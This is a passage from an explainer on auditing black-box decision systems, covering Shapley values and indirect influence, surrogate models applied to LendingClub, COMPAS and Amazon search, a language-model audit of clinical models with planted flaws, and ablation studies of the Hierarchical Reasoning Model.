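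The argument for the Shapley value rests on H. Peyton Young's proof that it is the only way to divide the credit so that interchangeable factors get equal shares, the shares add up to the total effect, and a factor's share never falls when its contributions rise. Datta and colleagues accept that other methods are reasonable. The Banzhaf index, for example, averages over sets of factors instead of orders. If any one of three filters is enough to cause a refusal, the Shapley value gives each filter 1/3 of the credit, while the Banzhaf index gives each 1/4 and leaves a quarter of the effect unassigned.

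Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because 20 factors form more than a million sets, so testers estimate the values from random samples. With 37,000 samples, Datta and colleagues' program took about 7 seconds to explain one decision made by a simple logistic regression, and about 42 minutes for a support vector machine, a slower type of model.

One of their explanations concerned a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a census model classified as a low earner. He had reported capital gains of over $14,000, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. Most of the weight in the Shapley values fell on his marital status, family relationship and education, rather than on his ethnicity or country of origin, as he might have suspected.

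Each of the lender's two filters is still a driver, and one-at-a-time tests miss it only if every applicant tested fails both. A tester can vary the applicants or change factors in pairs, of which 20 factors have 190. (Parts of a neural network can also compensate for one another, which complicates tests that remove components.)

### Influence that passes through other inputs

Correlated inputs can also stand in for one another. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes an input's direct influence, which is the effect of changing the input itself, from its indirect influence, which is the effect of what the other inputs reveal about it. The paper gives the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcode in segregated cities, so race had an indirect influence but no direct one.

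To measure indirect influence, Adler and colleagues alter the other inputs until none of them can be used to predict the one under study. They then run the unchanged model on the altered data and compute

indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data.

The invented lender's published rule, which has no postcode term, can show how the alteration works. Suppose three applicants from listed postcodes earn 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and three from elsewhere earn 60, 70 and 80. At a debt ratio of 20% the rule approves incomes of 50 or more, so it refuses only the applicant earning 40. The tester ranks each group by income and moves everyone to the midpoint of the two incomes at their rank. Both groups now earn 50, 60 and 70. Income no longer gives any clue to postcode, but people who earned more than others in their own group still do. The rule approves all six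 applicants on the altered data, so removing the trace of postcode has changed one decision in six. (With more than two groups, the tester uses the median income at each rank.)

Adler and colleagues checked the method on artificial data for which they knew the answer. Input A was a row number that determined the correct class, B was twice A, C was minus A, and the other two inputs were a random number and a constant. A decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no splits, classified every case correctly using A alone. The researchers compared their results with those of a direct test by Henelius and colleagues, which randomises one input and leaves the others unchanged.

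| Input removed | Decisions unchanged in the direct test | Decisions unchanged in Adler and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 53% |
| C | 100% | 53% |
| Random number | 100% | 96% |
| Constant | 100% | 100% |

With two classes of equal size, guessing would achieve 50%. The direct test correctly identified A as the only input the tree used. The indirect test made B and C look almost as influential, because removing their traces meant altering A. For a support vector machine trained on the same data, randomising any one of A, B and C left about 87% of decisions unchanged, whereas removing the traces of any one left 50% unchanged. The model probably used all three inputs, so when one was randomised the other two largely compensated, much as one of the lender's filters compensates for the other.

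On real census data, randomising sex or race changed practically none of a decision tree's decisions. Removing traces of sex from the other inputs changed 13% of decisions, and removing traces of race changed 8%. A company would be right to claim that this tree did not use a person's sex directly, but the 13% would be strong evidence against a claim that its decisions had nothing to do with sex. An indirect audit can contradict a broad claim of neutrality, but it can't by itself establish that the documentation has left out an input.

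QII gives different results for proxies. In a model that Datta and colleagues trained on the same census data, QII ranked marital status first by influence, relationship third and sex ninth. Adler and colleagues object that this ranking misses the influence that marital status and relationship share. But QII is designed to break correlations so that it can isolate what the model does with each input.

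Adler and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not remove every trace of an input, because it alters the other inputs one at a time. Two inputs might each give no clue to a person's race but reveal it in combination. Results are also noisy when the model is poor. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the ranking of inputs looked arbitrary, and for one neural network, partly removing some inputs made the predictions more accurate. Adler and colleagues got steadier results by counting how many of the model's decisions changed, whether or not they had been correct. This count is also better for checking documentation, because the aim there is to learn how the system decides, not how often it is right.

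They also compared their rankings with a direct audit based on surrogate models, across three datasets. The rank correlation was 0.41 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.66). They take this as evidence of a close match, but the correlation is modest and the two audits measure different things.

### What to put in place of a missing input

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for explaining models that work on tabular data. The usual calculation starts from the model's average output and adds the person's actual inputs one at a time. At each step, the tester must fill in the inputs not yet added. Interventional replacement draws them from the whole population, which breaks their correlation with the inputs already added. Conditional replacement preserves that correlation by drawing only from people who share the inputs already added.

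*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows with a two-input example how much the choice matters. To adapt the example to lending, suppose a system approves all applicants who own a home and nobody else. The form also asks whether applicants pay property tax, but the system ignores the answer. Half the applicants own homes, and exactly that half pays the tax. The expected output for a homeowner (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) is as follows.

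| Inputs in place | Interventional replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Home ownership | 1 | 1 |
| Property tax | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of property tax is the average of what it adds when it comes before home ownership and when it comes after. Interventional replacement gives ½ × [(½ − ½) + (1 − 1)] = 0, and home ownership gets the whole ½. Conditional replacement gives ½ × [(1 − ½) + (1 − 1)] = ¼, because knowing that someone pays the tax tells us she owns a home. Property tax then gets as much credit as home ownership, although the system never uses property tax.

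Janzing and colleagues conclude that conditional replacement is wrong for this purpose. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Only the entered values cause the program's output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. Setting some of these values while the rest vary as they normally do is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and interventional replacement computes its result. They point out that SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, was defined in theory with conditional replacement but used interventional replacement as an approximation. They argue that the approximation is the correct method.

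Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, where interventional replacement came closer to the correct answer. The test can't settle the dispute, because they defined the correct answer as an input's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what interventional Shapley values give for a linear model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that which version to use depends on the question. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input. Interventional values assigned it no influence, while conditional values assigned it some because it correlates with the model's inputs.

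Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one by one. The predicted odds of default fell much further under the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising, since setting an input to its average is itself an intervention, but refused applicants ask about this kind of change.

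Conditional values did better in a test about biology. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they credited genes that the model had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to study would want that, but an auditor would not, because the dropped genes have no effect on the model's output.

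To find out what a system uses, a tester therefore needs interventional replacement, which never assigns influence to an input that cannot change the output. Conditional replacement measures what an input reveals about the decision among the people who apply. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to detect reliance on a sensitive trait that the developer has excluded, though they add that simpler correlation tests can also do this. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that an input's indirect effect is zero under interventional replacement.

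*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several further senses in which an input can be irrelevant. One is that a model trained without the input could predict just as well. The lender's system above decides every application by home ownership alone, but home ownership is irrelevant by this standard because a new model could use property tax instead. An auditor who tested by retraining would therefore miss its influence.

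The main objection to interventional replacement is that it creates people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be erratic. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management because impossible cases can make strongly correlated inputs look implausibly important. But conditional values are harder to compute, since the tester has to estimate how every group of inputs depends on the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes a compromise that restricts interventional replacement to plausible combinations. An effect that appears only in impossible cases still proves that the model can respond to the input, but it is poor evidence that the input changed the decision for any real applicant.

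An interventional value of zero does not prove that the system ignores an input. In a linear model, an applicant whose income is exactly average gets a value of zero for income, even though a higher income would raise her score.

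## Finding factors that nobody has listed

A tester who changes inputs or measures their influence learns only about the inputs they chose to examine. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) acknowledges that a method for checking hiring software has this limit. The method resets a list of sensitive inputs, such as sex, race and age, to the values of the advantaged group, then scores the candidate again. If the decision changes, those inputs affected it. This takes two queries per candidate, but the method "detects influence from the proxies it is given, and unmodeled proxies escape it".

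Barach's results suggest how much a method can miss when it corrects only for listed inputs. Barach trained a stand-in for hiring software on US census data, and it selected women at 7.8% of the rate for men. Reversing every decision that the listed inputs had changed raised this to 44.9%, still well below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to inputs such as education and working hours, which the method had treated as merit and left alone.

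### Imitating the system

A tester can search more widely by collecting every input on record and fitting a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the system's scores. *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) describes a method of this kind, later named Distill-and-Compare. It requires past cases with both the system's score and the outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted. The tester doesn't have to query the system or obtain the data its developers used.

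The tester first fits a surrogate to the scores, using all the recorded inputs, including any the maker claims to leave out. The surrogate has the form

score = base + h₁(income) + h₂(debt ratio) + h₃(postcode) + …

where each h is a curve that the computer fits to the data and the tester can plot. For the invented lender, the income curve would be a straight line rising 0.4 points per thousand, and the postcode "curve" would be two levels 8 points apart. The tester would see the penalty without having suspected it. Curves can also reveal a wrong form. If the lender stopped counting income above 80 thousand, the income curve would go flat there. Ordinary regression gives each input a single slope, and when Tan and colleagues tried it on a real risk score, it missed a discrepancy among the youngest people that the curves had revealed.

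The tester then fits a second model of the same form to the real outcomes, using the same people and inputs, and compares the two sets of curves on a common scale. Tan and colleagues refit both models on many random splits of the data to check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

Suppose the invented lender's borrowers repay equally well wherever they live. The outcome model's postcode curve is then flat, while the surrogate's drops by 8 points, so the lender is penalising people for something unrelated to repayment. A tester checking documentation mostly needs the surrogate, since a factor can drive a score whether or not it predicts default. The outcome model helps the tester judge whether the factor is justified and look for factors that are missing from the data.

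### When both models make the same mistakes

Suppose the records contain no postcodes. Half the lender's borrowers live in listed postcodes, and the two halves have similar incomes and debts. The surrogate can't distinguish the two halves, so it applies the average penalty of 4 points to everyone. Its predictions are 4 points too high for borrowers in listed postcodes and 4 points too low for the rest.

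Suppose also that 85% of borrowers in listed postcodes repay, against 95% elsewhere. The outcome model predicts 90% for everyone, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Both models are therefore too generous to the same people. The missing-feature test that Tan and colleagues added to Distill-and-Compare looks for this pattern by correlating the two models' errors. If each error is the actual value minus the predicted one, then

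covariance = ½ × (−4) × (−0.05) + ½ × 4 × 0.05 = 0.2

correlation = 0.2 / (4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.17,

where 4 and 0.3 are the standard deviations of the score errors and the repayment errors. In a sample of 1,000 loans, unrelated errors would give a correlation between about −0.06 and 0.06 in 19 cases out of 20. A value of 0.17 is strong evidence that the lender used something the auditor lacks.

Now suppose that 90% of borrowers repay in both groups. The outcome model's average error is zero in each, so the correlation is zero and the test misses the penalty, which still takes 8 points off every score in a listed postcode. The test can detect a hidden factor only if that factor helps to predict the outcome, so it misses arbitrary factors, the ones an applicant has most reason to complain about.

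The one sign of an arbitrary factor is that the surrogate's predictions are still wrong by 4 points for everybody. The tester can fit a much more flexible model to the same inputs. If that model predicts no better, the surrogate's simple form is probably not the cause, and either an input is missing or the scores are partly random. But this doesn't show which input is missing.

Errors can also be correlated even when no factor is missing. Debt might do more harm at low incomes, both in the lender's formula and in real life. Two models that add up a separate curve for each input would both miss this, so they would make similar mistakes. A tester who finds correlated errors should therefore check whether they persist in models that let inputs interact.

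### LendingClub's loan grades

Tan and colleagues applied their method to 42,506 loans that the peer-to-peer site LendingClub made between 2007 and 2011. They converted the site's grades, A to G, into numbers from 0 to 6 and gave both models 28 inputs. The surrogate's typical error was a quarter of a grade, which leaves about 3% of the variation in grades unexplained.

LendingClub's model probably ignored annual income and loan purpose, because the curves for both were almost flat. Both help predict default. In the outcome model, income had a strong effect, small-business loans were the riskiest, and wedding loans were the safest. Tan and colleagues suspected that the company ignored income because borrowers reported it themselves and could easily lie.

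The company's own documentation is consistent with this. LendingClub's *Form 10-K* (2010), its annual report to the US securities regulator, explains that the company set an initial grade from the applicant's FICO score, a standard US credit score. It then adjusted the grade for six factors: the number of open accounts, recent credit inquiries, the share of available credit in use, the length of credit history, the amount requested relative to certain limits, and the loan term. Neither income nor purpose is on the list. LendingClub also stated in the filing that it typically did not verify income.

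Without the filing, the flat curves would be weaker evidence than they look. One of the 28 inputs was the loan's interest rate, and the surrogate's curve for it was twice as steep as the outcome model's. But according to the filing, the grade determined the interest rate, so the rate could not have driven the grade. Including the rate also lets a surrogate predict the grade from it, which leaves less for the other inputs to explain. An input that did affect the grade could then have a nearly flat curve. Before fitting a surrogate, a tester should remove anything the system calculates after its decision.

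Income did matter at an earlier stage, because applicants could qualify for a loan only if their debts, excluding any mortgage, were below 25% of their income by the company's measure. Only about 10% of people who applied between October 2008 and March 2010 met the credit criteria and received a loan. Tan and colleagues' data covered only loans that LendingClub had financed, since only those could end in default. Their result therefore applies to the grade, and a factor that acted only by causing refusals would not show up in their data.

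In *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias* (Gallagher, 2017), computer scientist Brendan O'Connor says that approximations like these are reasonable if a company won't explain its system. LendingClub had published its grading factors years before, but the surrogate was still useful because it gave some independent evidence that the company graded loans as it said it did.

### The COMPAS risk score

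The method worked less well on COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Researchers disagree about whether the score is fair. Tan and colleagues used records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. The records contained only six inputs, including age, race, sex and number of earlier offences. The surrogate was typically off by 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, which leaves about half the variation in scores unexplained.

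A random forest, a far more flexible model that combines many decision trees, had the same typical error, so the surrogate's simple form was probably not the problem. Tan and colleagues think ProPublica's data probably lacks essential inputs, though they also mention the dataset's small size.

The two models did differ. The surrogate gave defendants aged 18 and 19 low risk scores, while the outcome model put the youngest at the highest risk. The surrogate also rated Black defendants and women as riskier than the outcomes justified, and white defendants and men as less risky. The two models agreed on how the number of earlier offences affected risk.

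COMPAS does not take race as an input, so the surrogate's curve for race presumably reflects inputs that correlate with race, some of them missing from the data. Tan and colleagues include race to detect this kind of indirect bias. But a tester checking a list of inputs could easily misread the curve as evidence that the list is false.

### Planting flaws to test the search

A tester who can query a system can choose which cases to try instead of relying on the cases in the records. Normally, the tester can't know how much such a search misses. Liu and Yang (2026) solved this problem in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* by planting flaws themselves.

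One study used eight models trained on data from a large stroke trial to predict either death within six months or a combined outcome of death or dependence on others in the same period. The models were of four kinds, from logistic regression to neural networks, and each used 25 inputs. The study also included three copies of each model, each with a planted flaw, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed.

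The first kind of flaw made the predicted risk too low for one subgroup of patients, such as those over a certain age with a particular symptom. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor. The third added an abrupt step, so that the predicted risk jumped or fell at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. The subgroup and step flaws shifted the log-odds by 1.0, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

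The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model. It could submit invented patients to a model and receive predictions, but could not see the model's internals or the code that added the flaw. It audited each model three times without knowing which ones Liu and Yang had altered, and had to report its findings in a form a program could check.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. Because the three runs on each model always gave the same result, the effective sample is 24 flawed models, and the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 80% to 99%. All three failures were on the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and gave the script a list of established risk factors. But the prompt to GPT-6 Astra also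 described the three kinds of flaw to look for.

The study is limited as evidence about unlisted factors because every flaw involved inputs the auditor knew about and was of a kind it had been told to expect. The result is good evidence that querying a system can reveal an input with the wrong form or weight. Liu and Yang accept that it does not show what a language model would find if it weren't told what kind of flaw to expect.

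### Too many reports

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had decided in advance how to check each report against the model. To pass, for example, a reported step had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, which would move a risk of 50% to about 56%. They expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 655 of the 1,089 they could check (60%) failed.

They then looked at the failures again and sorted them into three groups.

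| Reported problem | Reports checked | Passed | Real but too small | True only for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Effect in the wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup with the wrong risk | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described real features of the models. In 412 of them, the average effect was at least half the reported size but below the 0.25 threshold. In another 79, the model behaved as reported for at least 5% of the patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all the reports checked, might hold only for a patient GPT-6 Astra had invented, or not at all.

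This reading is reasonable, and it makes invention a much smaller problem than the 60% suggests. But Liu and Yang chose the thresholds for these groups after seeing the results, so the reading carries less weight than the check they had fixed beforehand. Some types of report were also more reliable than others. Of the reported steps, 9% were not found in the model, compared with 55% of the claims that an effect ran in the wrong direction.

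A list of problems can be hard to use even when every report is true. In the runs that found the planted flaw, it was almost always the first problem on the list, but a user wouldn't know whether there was a serious flaw to find. The lists for clean models were even longer, averaging 17 problems against 10 for the flawed models. Two of the four kinds of model produce steps by design, and these accounted for most of the reports. In 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem, and in 11 of those runs the program could not find the first listed problem in the model. Liu and Yang recommend using a language model to propose problems and a program to check each one before a person reads it.

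GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model. On average, its surrogates explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for those an analyst had fitted. Its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, and the analyst's had 42. A surrogate with 128 terms is useful for making predictions to test, but few people could read it as an explanation.

### Different explanations from equally good imitations

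A surrogate can match every recorded score and still be wrong about how the system works. Suppose everyone in the invented lender's records with a listed postcode rents, and everyone else owns a home. One surrogate takes off 8 points for a listed postcode, and another takes off 8 for renting. Both reproduce every score exactly. A tester can't decide between them from the records alone, but one who can query the lender needs only one more application, from a renter in an unlisted postcode.

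Outsiders studying Amazon's search results are in this position because they can't turn a competitor's product into an Amazon brand and search again. The news organisation The Markup ran thousands of popular searches in January 2021 and, in *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021), analysed the 3,492 whose first page included products that Amazon owned or sold exclusively. These made up 5.8% of the products on those pages but took the top spot in 19.5% of the searches.

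To find out why Amazon ranked some products above others, The Markup's journalists took 1,415 pairs of products that Amazon had ranked first and second, leaving out paid placements. They trained a random forest to predict which product in each pair came first. It used seven inputs, including a random number as a control, and was right 73.2% of the time. They then retrained it with each input removed in turn.

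| Input removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Amazon brand or exclusive | 63.5% |
| Number of reviews | 69.9% |
| Star rating | 71.9% |
| Shipped by Amazon | 71.9% |
| Among the most-clicked products | 72.2% |
| Random number | 72.3% |
| Sold by Amazon | 72.4% |

Removing the brand had by far the largest effect. Brand alone predicted the winner 70.7% of the time. The smaller differences in the table mean little, since even removing the random number lowered accuracy by almost a percentage point.

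"Sold by Amazon" comes last in the table, but this doesn't show that it is unimportant. Retraining lets the remaining inputs stand in for the missing one, and almost all of Amazon's own brands are also sold by Amazon. When The Markup tested each input alone, "sold by Amazon" was the best predictor after brand, at 61.5%.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) revisited this audit in *Rule of Thumb* by training five imitations of Amazon's ranking, including one with The Markup's settings and one with the software's default settings. All five were right between 69% and 72% of the time. They explained the imitations with SHAP, the package for Shapley values, and with LIME, which fits a simple model around each individual prediction. In The Markup's version, brand mattered most, followed by reviews, but the importance of the inputs changed when they switched to a similarly accurate imitation. Rawal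 and colleagues point out that a company could dispute an audit by choosing another imitation and arguing that the original finding came from the auditor's model.

Imitations that are about 70% accurate can easily disagree in this way, since each is wrong about roughly three pairs in ten. Closer imitations could disagree less, but the example of the renters shows that even one that matches the records perfectly may give the wrong explanation.

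Rawal and colleagues propose measuring instead how much knowing an input should change one's prediction of the system's output. Their method also ranked brand first, but gave "sold by Amazon" an important role, which they present as a finding that earlier analysis had missed. The method is another kind of surrogate, although they argue that it is safer because it needs no imitation. It fits a model to the same records by adding up a contribution from each input, while hiding some inputs at random during training. Because it measures what an input reveals about the output, it can credit an input that the system never uses, as conditional Shapley values do. For example, it can't distinguish between "sold by Amazon" mattering in its own right and merely indicating an Amazon brand.

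The evidence about brand is stronger because it doesn't depend on any imitation. Of the Amazon products in the top spot, 83.9% carried the label "featured from our brands", a placement no competitor's product could qualify for. In its reply to The Markup, Amazon did not dispute the data or the analysis, but stated, "We do not favor our store brand products through search". It called the labelled listings "merchandising placements" and did not count them as search results, although the page's source code placed them in the grid of search results. The labelled placements contradict Amazon's statement if "search" means whatever decides which product a shopper sees first, but the study can't refute the statement if "search" means only the formula that ranks ordinary listings. The US Federal Trade Commission later made a similar allegation in an antitrust complaint, according to The Markup's series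 *Amazon’s Advantage*.

### What a search can certify

When a search suggests a factor, the tester can prove that it drives the system's decisions by changing that factor alone, even if the suggestion came from an unreliable surrogate, a language model or a guess.

Querying a system can disprove its maker's claim to have listed every factor, but it can't confirm the claim. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers, and a tester will miss a rule that applies to just one of them unless they try that set. The system may also use things that aren't on the form, such as the time of day or a file that the lender fetches itself.

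As with paired tests, a tester with a large enough sample can still put an upper limit on how often an unknown factor matters. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 applications at random and finds that a formula with income, debt ratio and postcode reproduces every score. The tester can then be 95% confident that the formula is wrong for no more than about 0.1% of such applications.

Planted flaws make a failed search more informative. If a method has found 23 of 24 planted flaws, as GPT-6 Astra did, and then finds nothing in a new system, that is some evidence that the system has no flaws of the same kind and size, but not that it has no smaller flaws or flaws of other kinds. For example, an audit of the invented lender could not rule out a filter that refuses everyone who works for one small firm, because the 3,000 sampled applicants might not include anyone who works there.

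## Removing or replacing components

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what changes. For example, a tester could find a filter in a lender's system, switch it off and rerun the same applications. Ablation can test parts of a system that no applicant controls, but it usually requires access to the system's internals, known as white-box access.

### What to put in a component's place

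The effect of an ablation is a difference in output:

effect = output of the intact system − output with the component removed or replaced.

When a component is removed, the rest of the calculation usually still needs a number from it, so the tester has to supply one. Suppose the invented lender replaces its postcode list with a small model that rates the risk of each area. The ratings run from 4 to 16 and average 10. The lender subtracts the rating from the score and raises the base from 50 to 60 to compensate. An applicant with an income of 60 thousand and a debt ratio of 20% has 60 + 24 − 10 = 74 points before the rating. Her area's rating is 16, so she scores 58 and the lender refuses her.

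| What replaces her rating of 16 | New score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | 74 | −16 |
| 10, the average rating | 64 | −6 |
| 4, another applicant's rating | 70 | −12 |

Suppose one component of a scoring system subtracts points based on an applicant's area. It takes 16 points off one applicant's score and 10 points off the average applicant's. Deleting the component shows its full 16-point effect on her score, but 10 of those points are what an average applicant loses too. Replacing its value with the average isolates the 6 points she loses because her area is worse than usual. Copying in the value from another applicant's case measures how much the component contributes to the difference between their scores. In a neural network, researchers call this activation patching.

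Patching is especially useful with a counterfactual pair. Suppose the tester submits the same application twice, with different postcodes, and gets scores of 58 and 70. She then reruns the first application using the area model's rating from the second. If the score rises to 70, the whole effect of postcode passes through the area model. If it rises only to 66, the other 4 points come from another component, such as a fraud check that also uses the address.

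### Removing a part and retraining without it

A tester can take a component out of the finished system or build a new system that never had it. If the lender deletes the area model and changes nothing else, applicants from the worst-rated areas gain 16 points. If the lender instead drops the area rating and refits its formula to past loans, income may act as a proxy for the rating, and the lender may refuse mostly the same people as before.

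Removing a component shows whether the existing system relies on it, so this test can refute a claim that area plays no part in the lender's decisions. Retraining without the component shows whether a system needs it to perform as well, so that test can refute a claim that the lender's predictions depend on the area model for their accuracy.

Retraining takes more computation, and its results are noisier. The same design trained from two random starting points gives two different models, so a tester has to train several models of each design before attributing a difference to the component. But retraining is the only way to test components that act only during training.

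### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A paper that introduces an AI model usually attributes the model's performance to some part of its design. Outsiders checked this attribution in detail for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. They tested it on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM had only 27 million parameters, or weights, but reportedly scored 40.3% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

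*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a design inspired by the brain. A low-level module, intended for fast, detailed computation, updates its state several times. A high-level module, intended for slow, abstract planning, then updates once using the result. After a few of these cycles, the model produces an answer. An outer loop can then repeat the whole process, starting from the model's current internal state, until a learned stopping rule ends it or it reaches a maximum number of passes. During training, the model receives a correction after every pass.

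Wang and colleagues reported that replacing an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with "HRM's hierarchical framework and implementing ACT" (the stopping rule) more than doubled performance. This comparison changed at least two things at once, so it couldn't show which mattered. They also found that, after training on Sudoku, the high-level module's activity spread over about three times as many dimensions as the low-level module's. They saw a parallel with the mouse brain, but acknowledged that the evidence was correlational and left open whether the model needed this hierarchy.

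In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025), ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports testing HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which it did not consider meaningful progress. HRM had scored about 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Nobody had matched the public and hidden sets for difficulty, so some variation was normal, though this drop was at the high end. If the model had been overfitted to the public set, ARC Prize would have expected a score of perhaps 10% or less on the hidden one.

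ARC Prize then changed one part of the procedure at a time, retrained, and scored the results on the public puzzles.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Two passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score rises by 13 points |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| A fixed 16 passes instead of the learned stopping rule | Within a few points |
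| Training on the 400 target puzzles only, without 560 others | Score falls from 41% to 31% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Close to the best score |
| 30 altered copies instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

HRM's hierarchy contributed little to its performance, while the outer loop contributed a lot. Wang and colleagues' own transformer only matched an earlier system that ARC Prize puts at 21%. ARC Prize's transformer, trained with the loop and the rest of HRM's procedure, closed roughly three-quarters of the gap to HRM, even though nobody had tuned its settings.

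The two networks had the same number of parameters, but HRM did more computation. As *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, reusing the same weights many times saves parameters without saving much computation. Some of HRM's 5-point advantage may therefore come from the extra computation, in which case the hierarchy would account for even less of it.

The fall from 41% to 31% is harder to interpret. ARC Prize calls it relatively small and concludes that HRM mostly learns the specific puzzles it will be tested on. HRM trains on those puzzles' example pairs, but not on their test answers. But training on the other puzzles still accounted for about a quarter of the score, more than the hierarchy did.

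ARC Prize also separated the loop's role in training from its role in solving puzzles. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one pass. Giving the first model more passes during the test produced a smaller further gain. Most of the loop's benefit therefore came from using it in training, and a tester who only switched it off in the finished model would have underestimated that benefit.

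ARC Prize calls the loop "relatively under-documented". Wang and colleagues did describe it, with equations and code, but they presented the hierarchy as the main innovation and gave too little weight to the loop, which drives the system.

### Later tests of the hierarchy

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model: A Critical Supplementary Material*, tested HRM on very hard Sudoku puzzles. They removed the high-level module, doubled the low-level module from four layers to eight, and retrained. The retrained model did about as well as one with both modules.

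Ge and colleagues also found that the released evaluation code ignored the stopping rule HRM had learned in training and almost always ran the maximum number of passes. When they applied the rule in evaluation, accuracy on the Sudoku puzzles rose from 55% to above 90%. They concluded that stopping at the right time matters greatly when the model is solving puzzles, and noted that this contradicts ARC Prize.

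The two groups used different puzzles, which may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues had already reported that the number of passes mattered on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC-AGI. But there is reason to doubt Ge and colleagues' explanation for the improvement, that extra passes can spoil a correct answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, saw this happen on very easy puzzles with only one row or one cell to fill, where HRM kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. On the hard test puzzles, however, they found that later passes did not change correct answers. If that holds generally, stopping early can't explain a jump from 55% to 90%.

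*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tests the hierarchy by both methods. The paper first compares HRM with other networks on Sudoku puzzles. A transformer that made a single pass got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong, while networks that refined their answer over 16 steps improved steadily. One of these, a recurrent transformer with no hierarchy, solved slightly more puzzles than HRM.

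They then set the high-level module's state to zero at every step in the trained HRM, which lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points. Zeroing the low-level state had a similar overall effect. The trained HRM therefore relies on both modules, although a network trained without them does just as well. Wang and colleagues' claim was about why HRM performs well, so the relevant test is the comparison between separately trained networks, which is evidence against the hierarchy being the reason.

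When Rodrigues and Kang patched in the high-level state from a different Sudoku, HRM's answer shifted towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the digits printed in the grid. The state must therefore carry information about the particular puzzle. Zeroing the state could not show this, because accuracy would also drop if the network merely needed the state in order to run.

### Puzzle identifiers and voting in the Tiny Recursive Model

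ARC Prize also noticed that HRM isn't given a puzzle's example pairs when it solves the puzzle. It receives only the test grid and an identifier, and must have learned in training which rule goes with that identifier. It therefore can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier was not in its training data. The HRM team told ARC Prize that giving the model the examples directly had worked well on larger datasets of similar puzzles, but that identifiers had done significantly better on ARC's small dataset. ARC Prize did not repeat the comparison and left the effect of the identifiers as an open question.

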